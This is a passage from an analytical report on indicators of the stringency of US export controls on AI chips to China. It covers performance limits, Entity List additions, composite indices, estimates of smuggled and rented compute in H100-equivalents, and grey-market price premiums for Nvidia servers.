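Fixed limits also cover more products as ordinary chips get faster. In 2023, BIS tried to avoid this for consumer chips by exempting those that are not designed or marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. That limit is also fixed, so gaming chips that reach it lose the exemption, although exporters can use the notification procedure for them.

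The H200 decision can be seen as a correction for some of this drift. In the press release on the rule (BIS, 2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The new limit was 37% of the B300's TPP, close to the first limit's 30% of the H100's TPP in 2022. But exceeding the first limit meant that a chip needed a licence, whereas exceeding the new one makes a licence almost impossible to get. Within the year, the same limit was equal to 15% of the TPP of the newer Rubin chip.

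Performance formulas become outdated, as limits do. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an older measure of computer speed because it counted low-precision operations that even cheap processors could by then perform. BIS said this overstated the scientific computing power of some systems by up to a factor of two. The present formula counts these operations again because AI depends heavily on them. Stringency measures based on different formulas are not comparable.

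### How much the performance gap reveals

Del Sozzo and colleagues applied the 2022 limits, and the 2025 limits that repeat those of October 2023, to a dataset of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released since the mid-2000s. Neither set of limits covers any GPU released before 2019, but most released since 2020 fall under one or both. The 2022 limits cover the A100 and H100 but not the A800 and H800, which have slower interconnects. The 2025 limits also cover the A800 and H800, leaving the H20 and the smaller L20 and L2 as the fastest exportable models.

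One indicator is the yearly ratio between the performance of the fastest GPU Nvidia sold anywhere and that of the fastest one the rules let it export. By 2025 the ratio was 3.54 under the 2022 limits and 23.6 under the 2025 limits. It returns to 3.54 if the H200 counts as exportable, because the H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H800, the fastest chip exportable under the 2022 limits.

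These figures summarize well what the limits did to Nvidia's existing range, but they can be misleading as measures of stringency. In 2023, when the H800 was on sale, the gap in TPP under the 2022 limits was zero. It grew later only because Nvidia introduced faster chips and, by then, had no reason to make versions with slower interconnects. If the 2022 rule had remained in force, Nvidia would probably have sold China a Blackwell chip with a slower interconnect, and the gap would have stayed close to zero.

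The figure of 23.6 is probably too low for the period after April 2025. The study counts the H20 as exportable, but BIS had by then told Nvidia that exporting it required a licence, and the L20 and L2 are slower than the H20. The written limits didn't change, so any indicator based on them would have missed the most important tightening of that year.

The gap per chip is also much larger than the gap per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a dollar spent on the B300 bought 5.16 times as much TPP as one spent on the H20, and 2.57 times as much as one spent on the H200. For a customer who can link many weaker chips and pay for the extra electricity and space, the gap is closer to five times than to the per-chip figure of 24. Large training runs are harder to spread over many weak chips, so the per-chip figure is more relevant for them.

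The limits on processors before 2026 did not cover memory, which can be the bottleneck when a chip has to fetch large amounts of data. According to NVIDIA, the H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. It has 25% of Rubin's bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second but 11% of Rubin's TPP, so the gap between them is smaller on work that depends on memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although larger and faster memory is the main reason to prefer the H200. The January 2026 rule set a memory bandwidth limit of 6.5 terabytes a second, but only as a condition for case-by-case review.

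Memory is likely to narrow the apparent gap in future years too. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory size and bandwidth double every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as fast as computing performance, so a frozen memory limit would tighten more slowly than a frozen TPP limit.

Since 2024, separate rules have restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, which Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues mostly leave these rules out because manufacturers publish too little data on the size of memory packages. The rules could still increase the effect of the limits on Nvidia's chips by reducing the supply of Chinese substitutes.

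The study assumes that no company outside US control sells comparable chips, but it also reports that the H200 is only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. A Chinese company that could buy the 910C but not the H200 would therefore have faced a performance gap with the B300 of a little more than 3.54 times in 2025. Most couldn't buy the 910C, because Huawei's output was equivalent to only 5.3% of Nvidia's that year. The performance gap has to be read alongside the quantity of chips that buyers can get, including through renting computing abroad.

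### The share of products and models covered

Coverage can also be measured as the share of chip models that need a licence, but the result depends on which models are counted. Counting every Nvidia data-centre GPU since the mid-2000s would include many old models that no rule covers, so the share would be much lower than if only models now on sale were counted. The share also falls when Nvidia launches a chip for the Chinese market that doesn't need a licence. If eight of ten models need a licence and Nvidia adds two that don't, coverage drops from 80% to 67% without any change in the rules.

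Researchers who study many countries usually count product codes instead, often with the Global Trade Alert database. The database records each measure's type, the date it took effect, and the sectors, products and trading partners affected. Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department tightens export controls on advanced computing semiconductors* treats the October 2023 package, which covered chips, manufacturing equipment and supercomputing, as one export licensing requirement that affects 10 sectors and 55 products, or about 1% of the roughly 5,200 products in the international classification.

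A September 2024 rule on quantum computers, chip technology and 3D printing affects 3 sectors and 6 products, according to Global Trade Alert's *Introduction of export controls on semiconductor, quantum, and additive manufacturing items*. By this count, the 2023 rule was about nine times as broad. But the count does not show how much of the trade under each code the rules covered, or whether buyers could do without the goods. A rule that named only the two codes under which most AI servers and accelerators are traded could matter more than either of these.

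A count of countries can mislead in the same way. The October 2023 rule raised the number of destinations that require a licence for advanced chips from two, China and Macau, to more than 40. But the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would generally presume approval for exports to destinations outside the arms-embargo group, except for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. For most buyers outside the embargoed countries, the rule only added paperwork and some delay.

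Global Trade Alert also records whether a measure restricts or liberalises trade. Its entry *BIS eases license review policy for certain advanced computing exports to China* (2026) codes the January 2026 rule as one liberalising intervention, but the database doesn't score the size of a change. Subtracting liberalising measures from restrictive ones would therefore make the January 2026 rule exactly cancel the October 2023 rule, although the 2026 rule eased the treatment of only some of the chips that the earlier rule covered and none of the manufacturing equipment.

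The database groups export licensing with all other export-related measures, including subsidies. Anyone counting these measures needs to separate restrictions from subsidies, since they have opposite effects on trade.

### Counting rules

Counting rules is simpler still, and a count is often the only indicator available for comparing many governments. One Global Trade Alert collection lists 170 export restrictions on the semiconductor supply chain adopted by 37 jurisdictions since 2017. A government that restricts five minor products separately adds five to the total, while one that bans all exports of a material in a single regulation adds only one.

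The same problem affects counts over time for a single country. The table lists six of the main US changes from January 2025 to November 2026.

| Change | New published rules | Effect on exporters |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 1 | None on its main requirements, which BIS never enforced |
| Licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | 0 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's main AI chip for China |
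| End of plans to enforce the Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | 0 | Removed the prospect of worldwide licensing and caused doubt about Chinese firms abroad |
| New review policy for the H200, January 2026 | 1 | Made licences possible for much faster chips |
| Guidance on Chinese firms abroad, May 2026 | 0 | Closed a route that some firms had used |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | 1 | Required licences for large-scale rental and removed most of the Diffusion Rule |

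Rule counts are better evidence of how active a regulator is than of how strict it is. Counting every published rule as a tightening would give three tightenings, but BIS never enforced the first rule, the second loosened the controls, and the third tightened some controls while removing others.

### Entity List additions

Additions to the Entity List are easier to count, because BIS publishes the names. According to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) lists 82 entities added in two batches in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October. The 143 additions in 2025 were only slightly more than the 140 companies BIS listed on one day in December 2024.

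BIS then stopped adding companies. It removed one in November 2025 and made no changes in the first half of 2026. CSIS found that by 26 June, eight months had passed without an addition, the longest gap since 2008. At the earlier pace, BIS would have issued about seven batches in that time.

The pause followed a trade deal between the United States and China. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said the pause showed that "trade policy is overshadowing" a national security tool (Malay Mail, 2026). A lack of suitable companies probably doesn't explain it, because the United States had delayed listing DeepSeek and more than 100 Chinese firms, according to Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms*.

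Stopping additions did not remove any entity already on the list. The list held more than 3,400 entities in September 2025, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risk, and exports to them still needed licences. The number of entities on the list is a better measure of current coverage than the number of additions, which measures how fast coverage is growing.

But a list that stays the same becomes weaker, because listed companies can change their names or buy through new intermediaries. BIS used to respond with regular updates. A fixed performance limit, by contrast, becomes stricter as chips improve. Both were happening in the first half of 2026, and adding the two indicators together would hide these opposing changes.

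The count also gives every company the same weight. BIS attributes most of the rise in licence applications for listed Chinese firms to Huawei and SMIC, two names among thousands. Many other additions are small trading companies with few sales to lose. Only 23 of the 32 entities added in September 2025 were Chinese, and the others were mostly in countries through which goods might reach Russia or Iran. A count meant to track chip controls on China should exclude the non-Chinese entities and ideally weight the rest by what they bought before BIS listed them.

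BIS can also widen the list's reach without adding a name. Its Affiliates Rule applied the restrictions to certain foreign companies owned by listed ones (Egan, Fisch and colleagues 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 as part of the trade deal, and the suspension was due to end automatically a year later unless BIS acted. The rule would have brought many more firms under control, and its suspension would have released them, without changing the number of names on the list.

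### Text scores and composite indices

Another approach is to score the wording of regulations, for example by counting restrictive terms such as "must" and "may not". Such a score is objective and works for thousands of pages, but it measures the number of obligations, not how much trade they stop. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule offered exporters an easier review policy, but it also added nine conditions for applicants to certify or document and a set of qualifications for testing laboratories. A word count would rate the regulations as stricter after this rule, even though it led to licences for hundreds of thousands of chips. A total ban written in one sentence would score as mild.

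A composite index combines weighted scores for several features of the rules. The table shows an invented index with four features, each scored 1 if the regulations include it and 0 if they don't.

| Feature | End of 2024 | March 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier chips need a licence for China | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese-owned firms abroad need a licence too | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced chips need a licence almost worldwide | 0 | 1 | 1 |
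| H200-class chips for China face a presumption of denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Index with equal weights** | **0.75** | **1.00** | **0.75** |
| **Same, leaving out the unenforced worldwide rule** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0.50** |
| **Same, with half the weight on review policy** | **0.83** | **0.83** | **0.33** |

The same regulations give different results depending on how their features are scored and weighted. With equal weights, the controls look as strict in February 2026 as at the end of 2024, because the Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations and offset the easier treatment of the H200. Setting the worldwide feature to zero, since BIS never enforced it, shows a loosening of a third. Giving the review policy half the weight shows a loosening of three fifths.

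The scores also depend on legal judgements. The second feature gets a 1 throughout, in line with BIS's view that its requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad never lapsed. An analyst who thought exporters had good reason to ignore the requirement after May 2025 would enter a 0 for February 2026, which would lower the last version of the index to 0.17.

The weights determine the result, so an index is only as good as the reasons for choosing them. Equal weights also reflect a judgement, in this case that worldwide licensing matters as much as whether China can buy an H200. An analyst could instead weight each feature by the computing power it keeps from buyers, but would then have to estimate how many chips would have been sold and how fast they were. The legal text doesn't contain this information, though it does give the dates, products and review policies that the estimate must account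 for.

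## Indicators of what gets through: chip counts, computing power and prices

To estimate how much computing power a control keeps from buyers, researchers first have to estimate how much those buyers still get. They count the chips that reach China legally or illegally, along with those that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad. Prices are a check on the counts, because buyers in China will pay more than buyers elsewhere for a restricted chip if they can't get as many as they want.

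### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

A plain count would treat an H20 and a B300 as equal, although the B300 is more than 20 times as fast. Researchers therefore convert each chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance, written "H100e". They usually divide the chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study by the research institute Epoch AI, also uses this method. For Nvidia's recent chips, dividing the TPPs gives the same answer. The H20 comes to about 0.15 H100e, the B200 to about 2.5 and the B300 to 3.54.

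Chipmakers rarely publish the number of chips they sell, so most counts start from revenue:

H100e = revenue ÷ average price × speed relative to the H100

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s to China between February and April 2025. Epoch AI puts the average price that year between $10,000 and $13,000, with a central value of about $11,400. At the central price, that revenue corresponds to roughly 404,000 chips, or about 60,000 H100e at 0.15 H100e per chip. The low and high ends of the price range give 69,000 and 53,000 H100e.

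H20 chips are easy to count because Nvidia reported their sales. For most other chips, Epoch AI has to divide Nvidia's total revenue from data-centre computing among them, using executives' remarks to investors. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% above and 15% below his figures. The A800 and H800 are harder still to count because Nvidia never published their sales, so Epoch AI infers the numbers from Nvidia's total sales to China at the time.

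The export rules can help catch conversion mistakes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, counts 32,500 of AMD's MI308 chips as 21,523 H100e, or 0.66 each. A chip that fast would have a TPP of about 10,500, more than twice the limit of 4,800, but AMD didn't need a licence to sell the MI308 to China until April 2025, so the conversion is probably too high. Correcting it would reduce ChinaTalk's total for legal imports by less than 5%.

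H100-equivalents measure only how fast a chip does arithmetic. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has a lot of memory bandwidth, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 was therefore a bigger loss to Chinese companies than 0.15 H100e per chip suggests. Epoch AI has since built an index of how well chips run models, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

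For Chinese chips, by contrast, H100e probably overstates useful computing power. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e on paper, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. A developer may get much less useful work out of 1,000 H100e of Huawei chips than out of 1,000 H100s.

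### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk adds up every way a Chinese company can get computing power. Its figures cover chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales of chips made for China, plus a share of earlier A100 sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation based on reported sellers and cases |
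| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and analysts' estimates |
| Computing used remotely abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centres |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

The figures for legal imports and Chinese chips are the best documented, and Huawei made more than three quarters of the Chinese total. Over half of the 2.8 million comes from the two least certain rows. A second ChinaTalk article started from the computing needed to train and run China's AI models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk takes the match as a sign that its estimates are roughly right, but it claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude, and estimates with ranges this wide can easily agree by luck.

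Epoch AI's figures imply that China has about 1.9 million H100e of computing power inside the country. It estimates that about 1.2 million of this comes from legal imports and domestic production, and 660,000 from smuggled chips. The total is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million, which excludes remote access. The two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

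Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of all AI computing power sold since 2022 at about 10%, including chips China makes itself, and the American share at 72%. These shares depend on a world total that is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, and a few months later ChinaTalk used an Epoch AI figure of 20 million. A stock of 1.8 million H100e would be 12% of the lower figure and 9% of the higher one. As with Nvidia's revenue, China's share can fall while its supply grows.

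Converting official figures into this unit can also cause confusion. According to a reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16 bits and two at 8 bits, so the Chinese figure equals about 1.6 million H100e if the government counted 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if it counted 8-bit operations.

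### Missing data on supercomputers

Another approach is to count large computing clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, with data mostly from company announcements and public lists. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China 15%.

The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. China's share in the dataset is accurate only if the dataset covers about the same proportion of Chinese and foreign performance. For example, if it covers 15% of performance outside China, China's true share would be 12% with 20% coverage of Chinese performance and 21% with 10% coverage.

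Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution between countries is broadly representative. They say Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but that this has not affected the dataset's coverage. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who use Epoch AI's data on Chinese systems, are more cautious and treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Export controls give Chinese owners a reason to stop announcing clusters of restricted chips, so a dataset built from announcements could show growth in China slowing after a new rule even if the same number of chips arrived.

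Pilz and colleagues also point out that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who uses it, since many are available over the internet. Such counts are best for comparing individual sites. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Estimating smuggling

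The best-known early estimate of smuggling comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

As part of its research, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implies about 100,000 H100s in total. CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and several may advertise the same goods.

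CNAS turned such evidence into an annual figure by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI uses nearly the same inputs for 2024, with 38 to 150 sellers each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, or 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through resellers, which raises the total to about 144,000.

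Epoch AI also makes an estimate from the supply side, using court cases and press investigations of chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly 90%:

- US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of servers, worth about 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifically claims that $510 million of them reached China.
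- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are worth about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

Most of the allegations remain unproven. One case that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s, less than 1% of the total.

Epoch AI then has to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. Its median assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of the total, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. This guess affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If 130,000 H100e of the known cases reached China, the total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10% and about 160,000 at 80%. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks,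 counted only chips that appeared in documents from a six-month period and says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume".

The table shows the three main estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets. Epoch AI calculated the CNAS figure in H100e from a median of 136,000 chips, about a third of which were older A100s.

| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
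| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

These estimates agree more closely than independent estimates would be expected to, because they share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method and many of its inputs. ChinaTalk also counted every chip smuggled in 2024 as a full H100e, so its figure for that year is higher than Epoch AI's conversion of the same CNAS estimate.

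New prosecutions also raise estimates of smuggling, so an estimate can go up because the government is enforcing the rules more strictly. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public, although the number of chips that had crossed the border was the same.

Customs data offer evidence that doesn't depend on sellers or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, because servers assembled in Malaysia and sold through a dealer in Hong Kong would produce the same gap. Analysts also can't add the $3 billion to Epoch AI's other totals, because both may include some of the same chips.

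### Chips in third countries

Smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use outside China. Some of those chips belong to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which by one account bought hundreds of thousands before the May 2026 guidance. Others are rented from foreign cloud companies. Epoch AI assigns each chip to its owner, so a chip that ByteDance rents from the American company Oracle counts as Oracle's.

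ChinaTalk tried to include both in its estimate of 1.03 million H100e. It assigned a range to each known or reported project, such as an Oracle cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, added allowances for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and multiplied the result to cover undiscovered projects. ChinaTalk calls this figure "the mother of all uncertainties".

The documented cases are much smaller. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* relays a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that rented 32 server racks from an Indonesian company. With 72 GPUs per rack and 2.5 H100e per GPU, the racks provide about 5,800 H100e, or 0.6% of ChinaTalk's median.

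An upper bound on how much compute Chinese companies rent is easier to calculate. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and removes chips that nobody can rent, leaving about 9 million. Other customers obviously use most of these. The amount that Chinese companies rent could be anywhere from a few tens of thousands to well over a million H100e and still be consistent with what companies have published.

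ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is a weak objection, since chips in a training run communicate mostly with others in the same data centre. As a reader of its article pointed out, Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

### Whether a leak lowers stringency

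Smuggling makes a control less stringent because it lets through trade that the control would otherwise stop. It reduces how much the control constrains buyers and sometimes affects how officials apply it, but it does not change which products need a licence. Renting computing power abroad also makes a control constrain buyers less, even when no chip crosses China's border.

A leak can also make a control less effective while barely changing how strict it is. If a control stops a million chip sales but smugglers get 2,000 chips to a weapons laboratory, the control is still very strict, but it may have failed at its main purpose. If smugglers instead get 300,000 chips to video game companies, the control is much less strict, although it may still be slowing the military.

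How much smuggling reduces the stringency of the controls depends on how many chips China would have bought without them. Nvidia had shipped roughly 13 million H100e by October 2025, including about 400,000 sold legally to China. (This counts each Blackwell as 2.9 H100e, the average for Epoch AI's mix of B200s and B300s.) China accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2023, when the H800 was still legal. At the same share of the 13 million, it would have bought about 2.5 million H100e, so the controls prevented legal sales of about 2.1 million H100e. Smuggling replaced about a third of these lost sales by Epoch AI's median estimate, and between 14% and 77% across its range.

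China might well have bought a smaller share than 19%, because American companies increased their spending so quickly. If its share had been 10%, the controls prevented only about 0.9 million H100e of legal sales, and the median estimate of smuggling would replace almost three quarters of them. In the 19% case, including ChinaTalk's median estimate of computing power used abroad would raise the replaced share from a third to about four fifths, although Chinese companies would have used some foreign data centres even without the controls.

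### What a price premium measures

Counting leaked chips requires guesses about what people are trying to hide. Using prices requires fewer guesses, because shortages push prices up. If a government limits the number of chips entering a country, sellers can raise the price until buyers want only that many. An export tax that cut sales to the same number would raise the price by the same amount. The gap between the price in the restricted market and the price elsewhere therefore directly measures the control's export-tax equivalent, with no need to assume an elasticity.

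Some of the gap covers costs other than scarcity, which analysts usually subtract:

premium = (P − T − M − R) / W − 1

P is the price in the restricted market, W is the price elsewhere, T is the cost of transport, M is the dealer's normal margin and R is what smugglers charge for the risk of being caught.

Suppose a server costs $500,000 in the United States and $900,000 in China. Transport costs $10,000, a normal dealer's margin is $40,000 and smugglers charge $150,000 for the risk. The raw price gap is 80% of the US price. Subtracting transport and the dealer's margin leaves 70%, and subtracting the risk payment as well leaves 40%.

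Subtracting R leaves 40%, the extra profit that scarcity gives to whoever has chips to sell. If anyone could smuggle at the same cost, competition would push this profit to zero, even though Chinese buyers would still pay far more than Americans. The 70% is the better measure of stringency because it includes what buyers pay for the risk that the control creates. At an elasticity of 2, a price 70% higher would reduce purchases by about 65%, which analysts could compare with the chip counts.

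### What Chinese buyers have paid

Buyers in China paid almost no premium under the October 2022 rule. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that servers with eight H800s sold in China for about 2 million yuan ($280,000), while a comparable H100 server cost about $270,000 elsewhere. This gap of about 4% fits the view that the first rule hardly constrained buyers.

Banned H100s resell for much more than the manufacturer's price. Three of the cases in Epoch AI's database give total resale prices, which work out at about $48,000, $50,000 and $51,500 a chip. The first is 28% above the manufacturer's price and the third is 106% above it, while the second case has no manufacturer's price. Most of the difference between the two premiums comes from the manufacturer's price, which is about $37,500 a chip in the first case and $25,000 in the third.

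The best price series comes from news reports and covers servers with eight B300s, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* gives the Reuters figures for late 2025 and April 2026, and Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives the Financial Times' figures for June. The last two rows are from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) and *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a post on the aggregator site Freedom Bunker that gives South China Morning Post figures.

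| Date | Price in China | US price in the same report | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | About $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | 2.8 |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | – | 5 to 6 |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 3.9 |

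The last two rows are a week apart and show similar Chinese prices, but the markup in one report is about twice that in the other. US prices for "a B300 server" range from $400,000 to $1.2 million, probably because the reports cover different brands and configurations. The ratio of Chinese to US prices therefore can't be trusted to within a factor of two. It is much more certain that the ratio rose, because the Chinese price increased 5.5-fold in a year and the US price at most 2.4-fold.

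Prices of other chips rose as well. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, went from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 by June, according to Thubron. James (2026) reported that month, in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Many A100s were already in China, and selling one of those involves no new smuggling risk, so scarcity probably explains most of the increase in their price.

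### Rental prices

Rents are a better guide than purchase prices to what computing power is worth now, because a buyer is also paying for several years of future use. In April 2026 The Standard reported rents in China of up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server on a one-year contract, or about $4.65 an hour per GPU. Epoch AI assumed $3 an hour for comparable chips in 2025 when it checked its estimates against the revenue of CoreWeave, an American cloud company.

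The comparison would give a premium of 55%, but US rental prices rose a lot in 2026. By October, renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour, according to a price tracker cited by Freedom Bunker. Comparing this with the April figure would suggest that Chinese companies paid less than American ones. Short rentals also usually cost more per hour than one-year contracts, so a useful comparison needs prices from the same month and for the same type of contract.

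Changes in rents around the November 2026 remote-access rule are more convincing. Between October and late November the US rent fell 7%, to $7.19, while a Chinese reseller said that rents in China had risen nearly 10% since the middle of November. Chinese rents therefore rose by up to 18% relative to US rents. We would expect this if the rule stopped Chinese companies from renting abroad and left foreign data centres with spare chips. Freedom Bunker also quotes a Goldman Sachs specialist who noticed an unusual number of used B300 systems for sale after the rule. However, the evidence from China is one reseller's account of about two weeks, and we need several more months of data to be sure.

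At US rental rates, the $3 million price of a server in China would pay for about six years of continuous use. The US purchase price of $770,000 to $1.2 million would pay for one and a half to two and a half years. Some Chinese buyers must have been unable to rent at close to the US price or have expected the shortage to last.

### Shortages, thin markets and small premiums

A worldwide shortage raises prices in every country, so a high Chinese price alone is not evidence of a strict control. Dividing it by the price elsewhere removes the shared increase, but only if people can buy at that foreign price. Nvidia often keeps its list prices steady during a shortage and makes customers wait, so resale prices are the right comparison for a market made up of resellers. If the official US price of a server is $500,000 and an American who needs one immediately pays $700,000, a Chinese price of $900,000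 is a premium of 29%, not 80%.

Most reported prices are asking prices from a handful of anonymous dealers. The 22 million yuan figure comes from three resellers, one of whom said that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" for both sale and rent. If nobody can buy at the quoted price, the true premium is higher than the quoted one. The price also understates the barrier because Nvidia provides no service or support for smuggled servers, so a Chinese buyer who pays the US price gets less for the same money.

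A small premium is harder to interpret than a large one. In late 2025 a B300 server cost only about 14% more in China than in the United States, although the chip was banned. Chinese companies might not have wanted many, or smugglers might have been bringing in enough to meet demand. Estimates of how many chips were smuggled help to decide between these explanations. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 480,000 H100e into China in 2025. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* cites the Financial Times' finding that at least $1 billion of chips were smuggled in the months after the H20 restriction. One distributor said "There's no shortage", according to the Financial Times report *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. The small premium was therefore much more likely to result from weak enforcement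 than from weak demand.

Reuters' sources attributed the 2026 increase partly to the prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder in March, which frightened suppliers, and partly to demand for computing from Chinese technology companies. Three Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models had grown as much as six or seven times since December. Growing demand can make a control more stringent even if officials do nothing new, so a rising premium shows that the control has become more stringent but not how much of the change came from policy.

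Part of the premium also comes from Beijing, which was holding back licensed H200s by the autumn. Reuters' sources said in April that uncertainty over H200 exports was pushing up the price of the B300. H200 prices could separate the effects of the two governments' restrictions. The gap between Hong Kong and US prices would measure what American restrictions add, including the 25% tariff if Nvidia passed it on, and the gap between Hong Kong and mainland prices would measure what Chinese restrictions add.
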